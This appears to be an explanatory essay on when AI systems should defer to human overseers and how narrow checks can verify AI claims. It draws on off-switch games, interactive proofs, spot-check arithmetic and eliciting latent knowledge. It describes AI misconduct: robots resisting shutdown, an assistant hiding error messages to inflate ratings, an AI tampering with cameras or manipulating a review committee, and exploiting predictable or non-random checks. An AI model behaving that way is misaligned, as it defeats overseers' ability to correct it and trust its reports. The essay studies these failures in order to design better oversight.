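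| What Rob thinks the booking is worth to Alice | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if Alice's answers are always right | Share of misleading answers above which Rob shouldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

So an AI that learns more about people's preferences also has less reason to tolerate their mistakes.

An AI can also learn from a person's answer without obeying it. Suppose the confident Rob does ask, 5% of answers are misleading, and Alice says no. There is still a 32% chance that she would like the hotel. If she would, she gains 45 on average from the booking, and if not, she loses only 5. Booking despite her answer therefore gains her about 11 on average, so Rob would go ahead if he treated her answer only as evidence. Neth points out that deferring means doing what Alice says, not just hearing her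 answer and then choosing.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that acts on what it works out they really want can serve them better than one that simply obeys. But it does worse if it has the wrong idea of what people care about or how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots might decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

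*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can ignore an order to shut down, with very bad results, if its model of human values contains a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. There is a one in ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the person could gain from all the other cases.

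The result is much better if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person can tell it to take the safe action, and switch it off if it does something else. The outcome is worth 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the robot works properly and zero in the others, or 0.9 on average. However, the disaster returns if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey argues that we need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the robot's entire model of human values, as it does in the off-switch game.

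### When each knows one fact

In the hotel example, only Alice has private information. Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game gives some to both sides. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant knows whether its code for deleting the files is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. Running it has these payoffs:

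| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A user with version 1.0 doesn't know which code is waiting, and running it would be worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. With version 2.0 it would be worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The user has each version half the time, so always waiting is worth 1 on average.

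The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four combinations are now worth +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well without further communication.

Asking the user about legacy code is a mistake because they would stop the AI from using it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. With modern code, the same answers are right for both versions. So an AI should defer when the fact the person knows is likely to lead them to the right answer in that case, even if the AI knows more overall.

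Letting the two share their facts would be better still. The payoffs in the table imply the following averages:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides alone | 0.5 |
| The assistant always waits for the user | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Either one decides after hearing the other's fact | 2 |

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this last result. If one party's information is redundant, the other can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows everything. One party can make its information redundant by telling the other all of it. If people could tell an AI everything relevant, a cooperative AI would therefore never need to defer to them. The informational case for deference is strongest for knowledge that people can't easily pass on, such as an experienced manager's unease about a plan.

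### Better information can mean less deference

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more to a better-informed person. Garber and colleagues show that this isn't always so, using a version of the game with three equally likely operating systems and two new types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the two do best when the assistant asks every time and the user agrees only on version 2.0. Their average payoff is then 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A immediately and ask only about code B, and the user should refuse only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, although the assistant asks half as often.

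The user now has the information to reject code B on version 1.0 and accept it on version 1.1. But this works best if the assistant asks only about code B. Otherwise the user would also reject code A on version 1.0, even though code A does some good there. By running code A without asking, the assistant lets the user infer that any request is about code B.

Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Letting it send one more message can turn an AI that always asks for permission into one that almost never does. If people ignore what the AI's request implies, giving them more information can make the joint result worse, so even a cooperative AI could have a reason to keep them less informed. Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what is possible, but they leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Still, the examples are a reason not to judge oversight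 by how often an AI asks for permission.

### When a request should count as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a person who knows how good or bad each outcome would be and an AI that knows how dangerous its plan is. The game's rules come from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The AI either acts or asks, while the person decides whether to trust it or check. The person can intervene only if the AI asks and they have chosen to check.

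In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The robot doesn't know how the operator weighs speed against accidents.

| Outcome | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
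| The item falls | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal retrieval | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Faster, but slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |
| 30% faster | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| **Average value** | **−840** | **+430** | |

Before hearing from the robot, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. At that probability, the retrieval looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

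Suppose requesting a review wastes time worth 100, and the operator treats the request as routine. The operator will still think the chance of a hazard is 30% and let the robot continue. The robot can foresee this, so it has no reason to ask. It goes ahead, with an average loss of 840, even though both sides want the same thing and the robot knew about the damage.

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator knows that the retrieval is worth −840, so the operator stops it and they lose only the 100. If the robot isn't sure that the operator would mind an accident, it should still ask if the chance that they would is more than about 12% (100/840). This threshold doesn't depend on how rare hazards are.

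The robot's requests are less useful as warnings if it asks too often. With these payoffs, the operator should stop a retrieval only if the chance of a hazard is above 34%. If the robot asks every time, the chance after a request is still 30%. If it asks about all the hazardous retrievals but only five in six of the safe ones, a request raises the chance enough to justify stopping. But if only 1% of retrievals are hazardous, the operator should ignore the requests unless the robot asks about fewer than 2% of the safe ones. A coding assistant that asks for approval of every command has the same problem, because the user learns nothing about a command from the request.

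This seems to conflict with the off-switch game, in which the robot should always ask. The two cases differ in who has the missing fact. Alice can stop a bad booking even if Rob sees nothing wrong with it, but the warehouse operator needs the robot to warn of a problem. A system that handles both cases could mark some requests as questions about what the person knows or wants, and others as warnings.

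The robot in Tong's model can't explain itself. A real one could tell the operator that the bracket is damaged, which would help if the operator believed it. Otherwise the operator may find out only through an accident. Nine in ten hazardous retrievals end with a toppled stack or a fallen item, which never happens when the bracket is sound, so one accident is usually enough to reveal the problem.

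The person doesn't have to be good at the AI's task for deference to work. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an AI had to cross a grid containing lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal, and when it intervened, it picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned to ask when it was near lava, the human learned to check there, and the AI completed the task without touching the lava.

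### Whether people will always know best what they want

The warehouse operator's advantage is knowing how bad an accident would be. People may seem more likely to keep this advantage than one based on knowledge of operating systems, because AI can't learn what people want from a settings file. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's fact-checking project, originally argued that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values.

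In a reply to their post, Charlie Steiner called this a convenient assumption that fails on hard problems. People give different answers in different contexts, and may reject one of their own answers when asked to reflect on it. They might prefer the result of a non-human process. Steiner also expected AI to become good at predicting what people will do in new situations, so we can't count on its ignorance about us to make it defer.

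Bridgers replied for the group that "accuracy" was a misleading word. People can be wrong about what their values imply, especially when they are rushed or badly informed. But if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. In this sense people are the *source* of information about their values, even when that information is hard to get.

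Bridgers gave the example of writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. People would answer questions and deliberate, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show what it implied in different situations. The people would then look for values missing from the draft. If their criticisms contradicted what they had said before, the AI could object, and they would have to reconsider.

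Steiner agreed that people are the source but thought relying on making them more accurate was hopeless. They are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read or how somebody framed an argument. Some people may also regard snap judgments as an important part of being human rather than errors to remove. Steiner would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict and act on the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Steiner added that an AI could manipulate a real committee more easily than a prediction built into its own decision-making.

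Bridgers asked how we would know that the predictions were accurate. Finding out would take some human input, though perhaps less once the AI had proved reliable. People would still have to check it from time to time, because their values change and the system might drift. It might also behave well in training and differently afterwards.

Steiner's argument seems right about the information. If an AI can predict what Alice will say about a hotel, her knowledge of her own tastes no longer gives her much advantage. Bridgers's question shows why we would still need people to test the predictions, but this could take much less of their time than deciding every case. Suppose a committee judges 300 randomly chosen proposals and the AI predicts every verdict correctly. We can then be about 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time on proposals like those. We would learn little from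 this test about new kinds of proposal, or about an AI that behaves differently when it knows somebody is checking.

### Predicting a verdict and having the authority to give it

If an AI could predict the committee's verdicts perfectly, the committee's information would be redundant by Garber and colleagues' definition, and under their model the AI would have no reason to consult the committee. In all these games, a person's decision matters only because it gives the AI information or uses information the AI lacks.

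People often treat someone as having the authority to make a decision even when somebody else can predict what they will choose. A surgeon may be sure that a patient will agree to an operation, but still has to ask, and can't operate if the patient unexpectedly refuses. Similarly, an election still has to be held even if a pollster has correctly predicted the result.

This reason for deference doesn't weaken as AI improves. It doesn't show that people will decide well, though, and it doesn't require them to decide everything themselves. Alice could save time by letting Rob book any hotel that Rob predicts she will like, and she would keep control as long as she can cancel the booking or withdraw the permission.

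An AI built only to maximise Alice's welfare might not respect that arrangement. If Alice tried to withdraw her permission, Rob could be confident enough to treat this as another misleading answer and carry on. To protect her authority, designers would have to make Rob obey her even when Rob expects her decision to be worse.

### When the AI doesn't share the person's goals

In all the games described so far, the AI is meant to serve the person, and Carey's robot fails to do so only because of a mistake. Overman and Bayati say they are modelling cooperation, not an adversarial AI.

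In the off-switch game, the robot accepts shutdown because it takes the person's refusal as a sign that its action would do harm. An AI that didn't care about the harm would not have this reason to accept shutdown. If Rob's only goal were to earn commission from hotels, Rob would book the room without asking, however uncertain Alice's tastes were.

When a person knows something an AI doesn't, any AI has a reason to consult them, but only an AI with the right goals has a reason to obey them. For example, an assistant that wanted to install its own program on a user's computer would need to know which operating system the computer runs. It could ask the user for the version number and then install the program without permission.

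Treating requests for review as warnings also becomes risky. Suppose the warehouse robot cares about speed but not accidents. It will never ask for a review, and an operator who has learned to take its silence as a sign of safety will be more confident in a dangerous retrieval than one who ignores the silence. The rules don't let the operator stop a robot that hasn't asked, though a real warehouse could have an emergency stop.

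Some researchers therefore make deference a requirement in its own right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that a robot never block a shutdown the person wants and never cause one the person doesn't want. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the off switch usable above the task, so no amount of success at the task can justify resisting shutdown. Nayebi proves that such an AI accepts correction in the partially observed off-switch game, the type of game Garber and colleagues study.

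An assistant that always waits in the File Deletion Game earns 1 on average, 0.75 less than it could earn by sometimes acting alone. Always waiting may still be worthwhile if the assistant might have other goals. Suppose a badly motivated assistant would reduce the user's payoff by 20 if it were free to act, and by nothing if it had to wait. Always waiting is then the better rule if there is more than about a 4% chance that the assistant is badly motivated.

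The calculation assumes that the rule also binds a badly motivated assistant, which is hard to ensure. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to rules such as maximising expected utility. So developers can't write a list of priorities into such a model and rely on the proof. They have to train the model to defer and then test whether it does, including when it is confident that the person is wrong.

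## Whether a narrow check can test claims the overseer cannot judge

An overseer can sometimes test a claim without being able to judge it directly. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person shows the friend a ball in each hand, hides both behind their back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. They then show the balls again and ask whether they swapped them. A friend who sees the colours will always know, but one who can't tell the balls apart has to guess, and will get ten answers in a row right with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After 20 rounds the chance is about one in a million.

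The only thing the colour-blind person knows that the friend doesn't is how the coin landed. Overseers can create this sort of advantage whenever they like, without special experience or access to a site. The advantage disappears if the friend can see the swap in a mirror.

The check is also narrow. If the friend passes, we know they can tell the balls apart, but not that the balls are red and green, since one might just have a scratch. Similarly, an AI might claim to hear a worn bearing in one of two engine recordings. An engineer could test the AI by repeatedly playing it one of the recordings at random and asking which it is. If the AI passes, the recordings differ in some way it can detect, but the difference might only be background noise.

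### Hidden choices in interactive proofs

In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover should nearly always succeed if the claim is true, and even a very clever prover should have only a small chance of convincing the verifier if it is false.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder, because the verifier needs to know that no relabelling works, and even 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

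*Lecture 15* (Sudan and Oshman, 2009) describes a protocol that works like the test with the balls. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover has to guess. The verifier only has to shuffle the labels and remember which graph it picked, even if the prover has to do an enormous amount of work.

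### Whether the choice has to be secret

A colour-blind person who announced each swap would learn nothing from the answers. But *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) showed that any claim that has an interactive proof with hidden randomness also has one in which the prover sees every random choice, though the verifier has to ask a different question.

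Arnon and Rothblum explain how this works for graphs in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*. Suppose each of two graphs has six points and no symmetries, so that its 720 relabellings all give different versions of it. The two graphs have 1,440 versions between them if they are different, but only 720 if they are the same. The prover can therefore show that the graphs are different by showing that they have more than 720 versions between them.

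To test this, the verifier announces a random rule that sorts all possible graphs into, say, 2,880 boxes, and picks one box at random. The prover has to produce a version that falls in that box, along with the relabelling that made it. With a suitable kind of rule, this is possible at least 37.5% of the time if there are 1,440 versions, and at most 25% of the time if there are 720. Over 400 rounds, we should expect at least 150 successes in the first case and at most 100 in the second. A verifier who requires 125 successes will make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time. The prover sees the rule and the box only after the graphs are fixed, so it can't choose graphs to suit them.

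Making the choices public gives an honest prover more work. The prover only has to recognise which graph it has received when the choice is hidden, but with public choices it has to search for a version that lands in the right box, which can take far too long on larger problems. Arnon and Rothblum show that no general-purpose conversion from hidden to public choices can avoid this problem if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. Efficient conversion is possible in some cases, such as when the verifier needs very few coin tosses.

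So in practice an overseer should usually keep the coin toss secret, since this takes little effort. The theorem also applies only to *random* choices. It doesn't imply that an overseer's knowledge of the world is unnecessary, because a public coin toss can't replace knowing that a worker is standing under a load.

### Using the verifier's own data

An overseer may also have data that the prover doesn't control. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who claims to have trained a good machine-learning model on lots of good data. The buyer can't repeat the training, but can test the model on some of their own examples.

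Suppose the buyer tests the model on 100 fresh examples and accepts it if it gets at most ten wrong. A model that is wrong 5% of the time will pass this test about 99% of the time, and one that is wrong 15% of the time will pass about 10% of the time. The buyer needs only 100 examples whether the seller used ten thousand or ten billion to train it. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that the gap between the data needed for training and for checking can be as large as we like, provided we know that a nearly perfect model of the relevant type exists.

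Without that knowledge, the buyer can't tell whether a model that gets 15% of the examples wrong is the best possible or much worse than a rival. The buyer can easily measure the 15%, but can't try every other model to see whether one does better.

The seller can sometimes help by proving that no other model would do better. Suppose the model has to be a single cut-off on a blood test, with everyone above it classed as ill. The seller points out that 15% of all patients are ill with readings below 40, and another 15% are healthy with readings above 60. Any cut-off of 40 or more misclassifies everyone in the first group, and any cut-off below 40 misclassifies everyone in the second, so every cut-off misclassifies at least 15% of patients. The buyer only has to check the two percentages on their own patients.

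Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss. They use similar certificates to show that, for a more complicated type of model, checking takes far fewer examples than training. For another type, the seller has to choose inputs and find out the right answer to each, while the buyer needs only random examples. But they found a third type for which checking takes nearly as many examples as training.

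Even with a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training as promised, buyers still need to test the model on their own data, because the seller might have used bad data or a method that happened to produce a bad model. A hospital's own records can reveal both problems, even if none of its doctors understands the model, as long as the records are new to the model and include the right answers.

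### Questioning an AI about its argument

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies these ideas to a person who questions a language model about an argument they couldn't have produced. The method requires a claim that is definitely true or false and doesn't change during the review. The person must also know how likely each check is to expose a false claim, whatever the model answers, and how often they carry out checks correctly.

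In the main example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that no speaker or room in the schedule is double-booked. The organiser lists every requirement this involves, such as Lee's talk not overlapping with Lee's panel. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a check fails, the review ends in a rejection.

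A running evidence score starts at 1, rises with each passed check and falls to zero if a check exposes a clash. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly. If the schedule has a clash, each check has at least a 1% chance of landing on it, and so at least a 0.9% chance of exposing it. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.991. For a schedule with a clash, the score can't rise on average, because the risk of falling to zero offsets the increases. The score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so this is also the most often that an organiser who accepts only at 20 will accept a bad schedule.

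Reaching 20 takes 332 passed checks, far more than the 100 the organiser would need to check every requirement once. It takes 1,663 if only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, because the follow-up checks are not guaranteed to add evidence. Extra checks also make a good schedule less likely to pass, since the organiser could make a mistake on each one.

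The method works much better when one error affects many of the possible checks. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The verifier can add up a random selection of the answer's columns and compare the sum with the one the original matrices should give, which can be computed without repeating the full multiplication. If an entry is wrong, the comparison changes depending on whether its column is included, so at least half of the possible selections expose the error. Five such checks would miss it at most one time in 32 if the verifier made no mistakes.

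Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person might do better with five checks like this than with one long multiplication. This result depends on assumptions they did not test about how hard each task is for people. They also cite earlier experiments in which each person judged only one step of an argument. Judgments of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

Their own experiments used language models on both sides. One model answered difficult questions and another questioned it before deciding whether to accept the answer:

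| Answering model and checking model | Questions | Right first answers accepted unchanged | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond (science) | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | 73% | 37% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | 25% | 32% |

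On the science questions, the checking models were much more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the 198 science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of those answers. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could be due to chance.

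These experiments don't test the guarantee, because the checking models chose their own questions and didn't keep an evidence score. They show that questioning can fail when the checks have no known chance of exposing errors. When the subject was too hard for Haiku, questioning Sonnet didn't help Haiku tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Spot checks are the simplest use of randomness. Suppose an AI system reports the location of every item in a huge warehouse. The manager can't repeat the whole inventory, but can walk to some randomly chosen shelves. If a share $p$ of the entries is wrong, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one wrong entry is

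$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 5% of entries wrong, 60 checks find at least one error with probability $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Rarer errors take many more checks:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If all 60 checked entries are right, the manager has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the entries in the inventory are wrong. That may be enough if each mistake wastes a few minutes, but not if a single wrong entry could send explosives to the wrong customer.

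The calculation assumes random checks. If the manager always checks the shelves near the office, an AI could get those right and neglect the others. The manager should also choose the shelves only after the AI has submitted the whole inventory, so that the AI can't correct just the entries it expects the manager to check.

The checks must also be correct. If the manager recognises only half of the wrong entries, the chance of finding an error in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If every wrong entry looks right to the manager, more checks won't help. And a manager who wrongly rejects 2% of good entries has a 70% chance of finding at least one "error" in 60 checks of a perfect inventory.

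Finally, the checked entries must represent the unchecked ones. Sixty good entries from today are evidence about the rest of today's inventory, but tomorrow the AI may face new products or run on a new model. The entries the manager can check may also differ from those they can't, for instance because some shelves are out of reach. An AI that suspects it is being tested may also behave better during the test.

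Spot checks work better when a few errors can't change the conclusion. Suppose an AI's conclusion depends on 10,000 small judgments that a person could make, but nobody has time to make them all. If one judgment could reverse the conclusion, the AI could lie about that one and spot checks would probably miss it. But if the AI would have to misreport at least 5% of the judgments, 60 spot checks would probably expose it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses the same condition, that a small fraction of wrong judgments can't change the answer, to construct proofs with a single AI. Debate needs two AIs and assumes that they are equally able and that one is truthful, which may be unrealistic.

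### The argument for learning what the AI knows

All these methods need a false claim to have some chance of failing a check the overseer can perform. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies cases in which a false claim would pass every such check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

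People who watch the video can't tell whether the diamond is still there or somebody has stolen it and tampered with the camera. But to predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the AI must in some sense have worked out that somebody will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train it to answer honestly whether the diamond is still there. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

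The obvious approach, training the AI on cases in which people know the answer, may not keep it honest in harder cases, because two very different systems would do equally well in training. One reports what the AI has computed about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, as when a theft is too clever for the person to notice, and an honest answer matters most in those cases. If some of the answers people give in training are mistaken, the system that predicts their beliefs will even score better than the honest one.

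*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if developers give feedback only on an AI's behaviour, they can't be certain of getting an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. For example, an engineer might correctly label 1,000 pieces of code as sound or faulty. An AI that learned to recognise faulty code and one that learned to predict the engineer's labels would give the same 1,000 answers. But if a new piece of code had a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first AI would report the flaw and the second would call the code sound.

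The theorem doesn't establish how likely this failure is, and training might usually produce the honest system. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* continues with the vault example and tries to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Another approach, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality in the hope that it will learn how to answer an ideal one. The paper cites evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

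The theorem is about training an AI to be honest, so it doesn't undermine a direct check of a particular claim. The warehouse manager finds a missing box by looking at the shelf, whether or not the AI is honest. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their limit on accepting false claims holds even if the model is dishonest, but their protocol doesn't reveal what the model knows.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

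Relying on what people can see does more damage when developers train the AI on those people's judgments, because training then rewards whatever looks good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while the user sees only the log. If the installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user discovers it later. If the log shows no messages, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and values the silent log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. The user therefore prefers a silent log to an error message, and training on this preference teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which Lang and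 colleagues call deceptive inflation.

A suspicious user causes a different problem. If they think a silent log means only a 10% chance of success, they will value it at −0.8, and the assistant gains nothing by hiding errors. But now a successful installation with a silent log looks bad too. The assistant can make a better impression by producing a long log of everything it did, even if reading it costs the user 1 and reduces the true value from 10 to 9. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if people's partial view leads training to a worse result than full information would, the assistant will show at least one of these two behaviours. (The proof assumes unlimited feedback, and that what the person sees depends only on what really happened.)

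If developers know what the user saw and inferred, they can sometimes work out the user's real preferences from the ratings. In the first example, though, the rating of a silent log gives them only the average, 7.6. A success worth 10 and a hidden failure worth −2 would produce this rating, but so would two outcomes worth 7.6 each. Developers would need ratings from situations in which the user can tell a success from a hidden failure.

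### When it helps to go and look

An independent observation can test a claim that the overseer could not otherwise judge. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. When the station's wind gauge jams, the reports always show no wind. If developers check the AI's answers against the same reports, they will reward it for repeating the mistake. If they check against another station, they will reward it for working out how windy it really is. An overseer who steps outside and feels the wind could provide the same correction.

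A check helps only if it would probably come out differently when the claim is false. The owner could walk into the vault and look, which would expose a camera showing old footage but not a good fake diamond. A jeweller's test would catch a glass diamond but might miss a better imitation.

Repeating an observation doesn't always add evidence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody has stolen the diamond, and that thieves leave a convincing fake half the time. If the owner visits and sees what looks like the diamond, the chance of theft falls to about 1%. A second visit leaves it at 1%, because a fake that fooled the owner once will fool them again. With the coloured balls, each round has a new coin toss, so a prover who has guessed correctly nine times still has only a 50% chance of passing the tenth.

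The overseer also has to understand what they observe. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends a person its laser scanner readings. The person has the same data as the AI but can't tell what shapes it represents. They could ask the AI to turn the readings into a picture, but they would then be relying on the AI again. It would be better to use a separate program they had tested on known objects, or a tape measure.

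Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are useful, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough AI might find a way to fool every sensor, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system. This objection is most serious when the AI chooses its plans by predicting whether they will pass people's checks, because it then has a reason to look for plans that defeat each new sensor, including a visit by the owner if it can predict the timing. Random checks may be enough for a warehouse inventory, but the Alignment Research Center wants a method that works even in the worst case.

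A narrow check also covers only what the overseer thought to ask about. Suppose the AI protects the diamond by sealing the vault while a guard is still in a side room. The owner could run every possible test on the stone and confirm that it is real without learning about the guard. The AI may well know that the guard is there, but the owner would have to ask about people as well as diamonds, and the AI would have to answer honestly.
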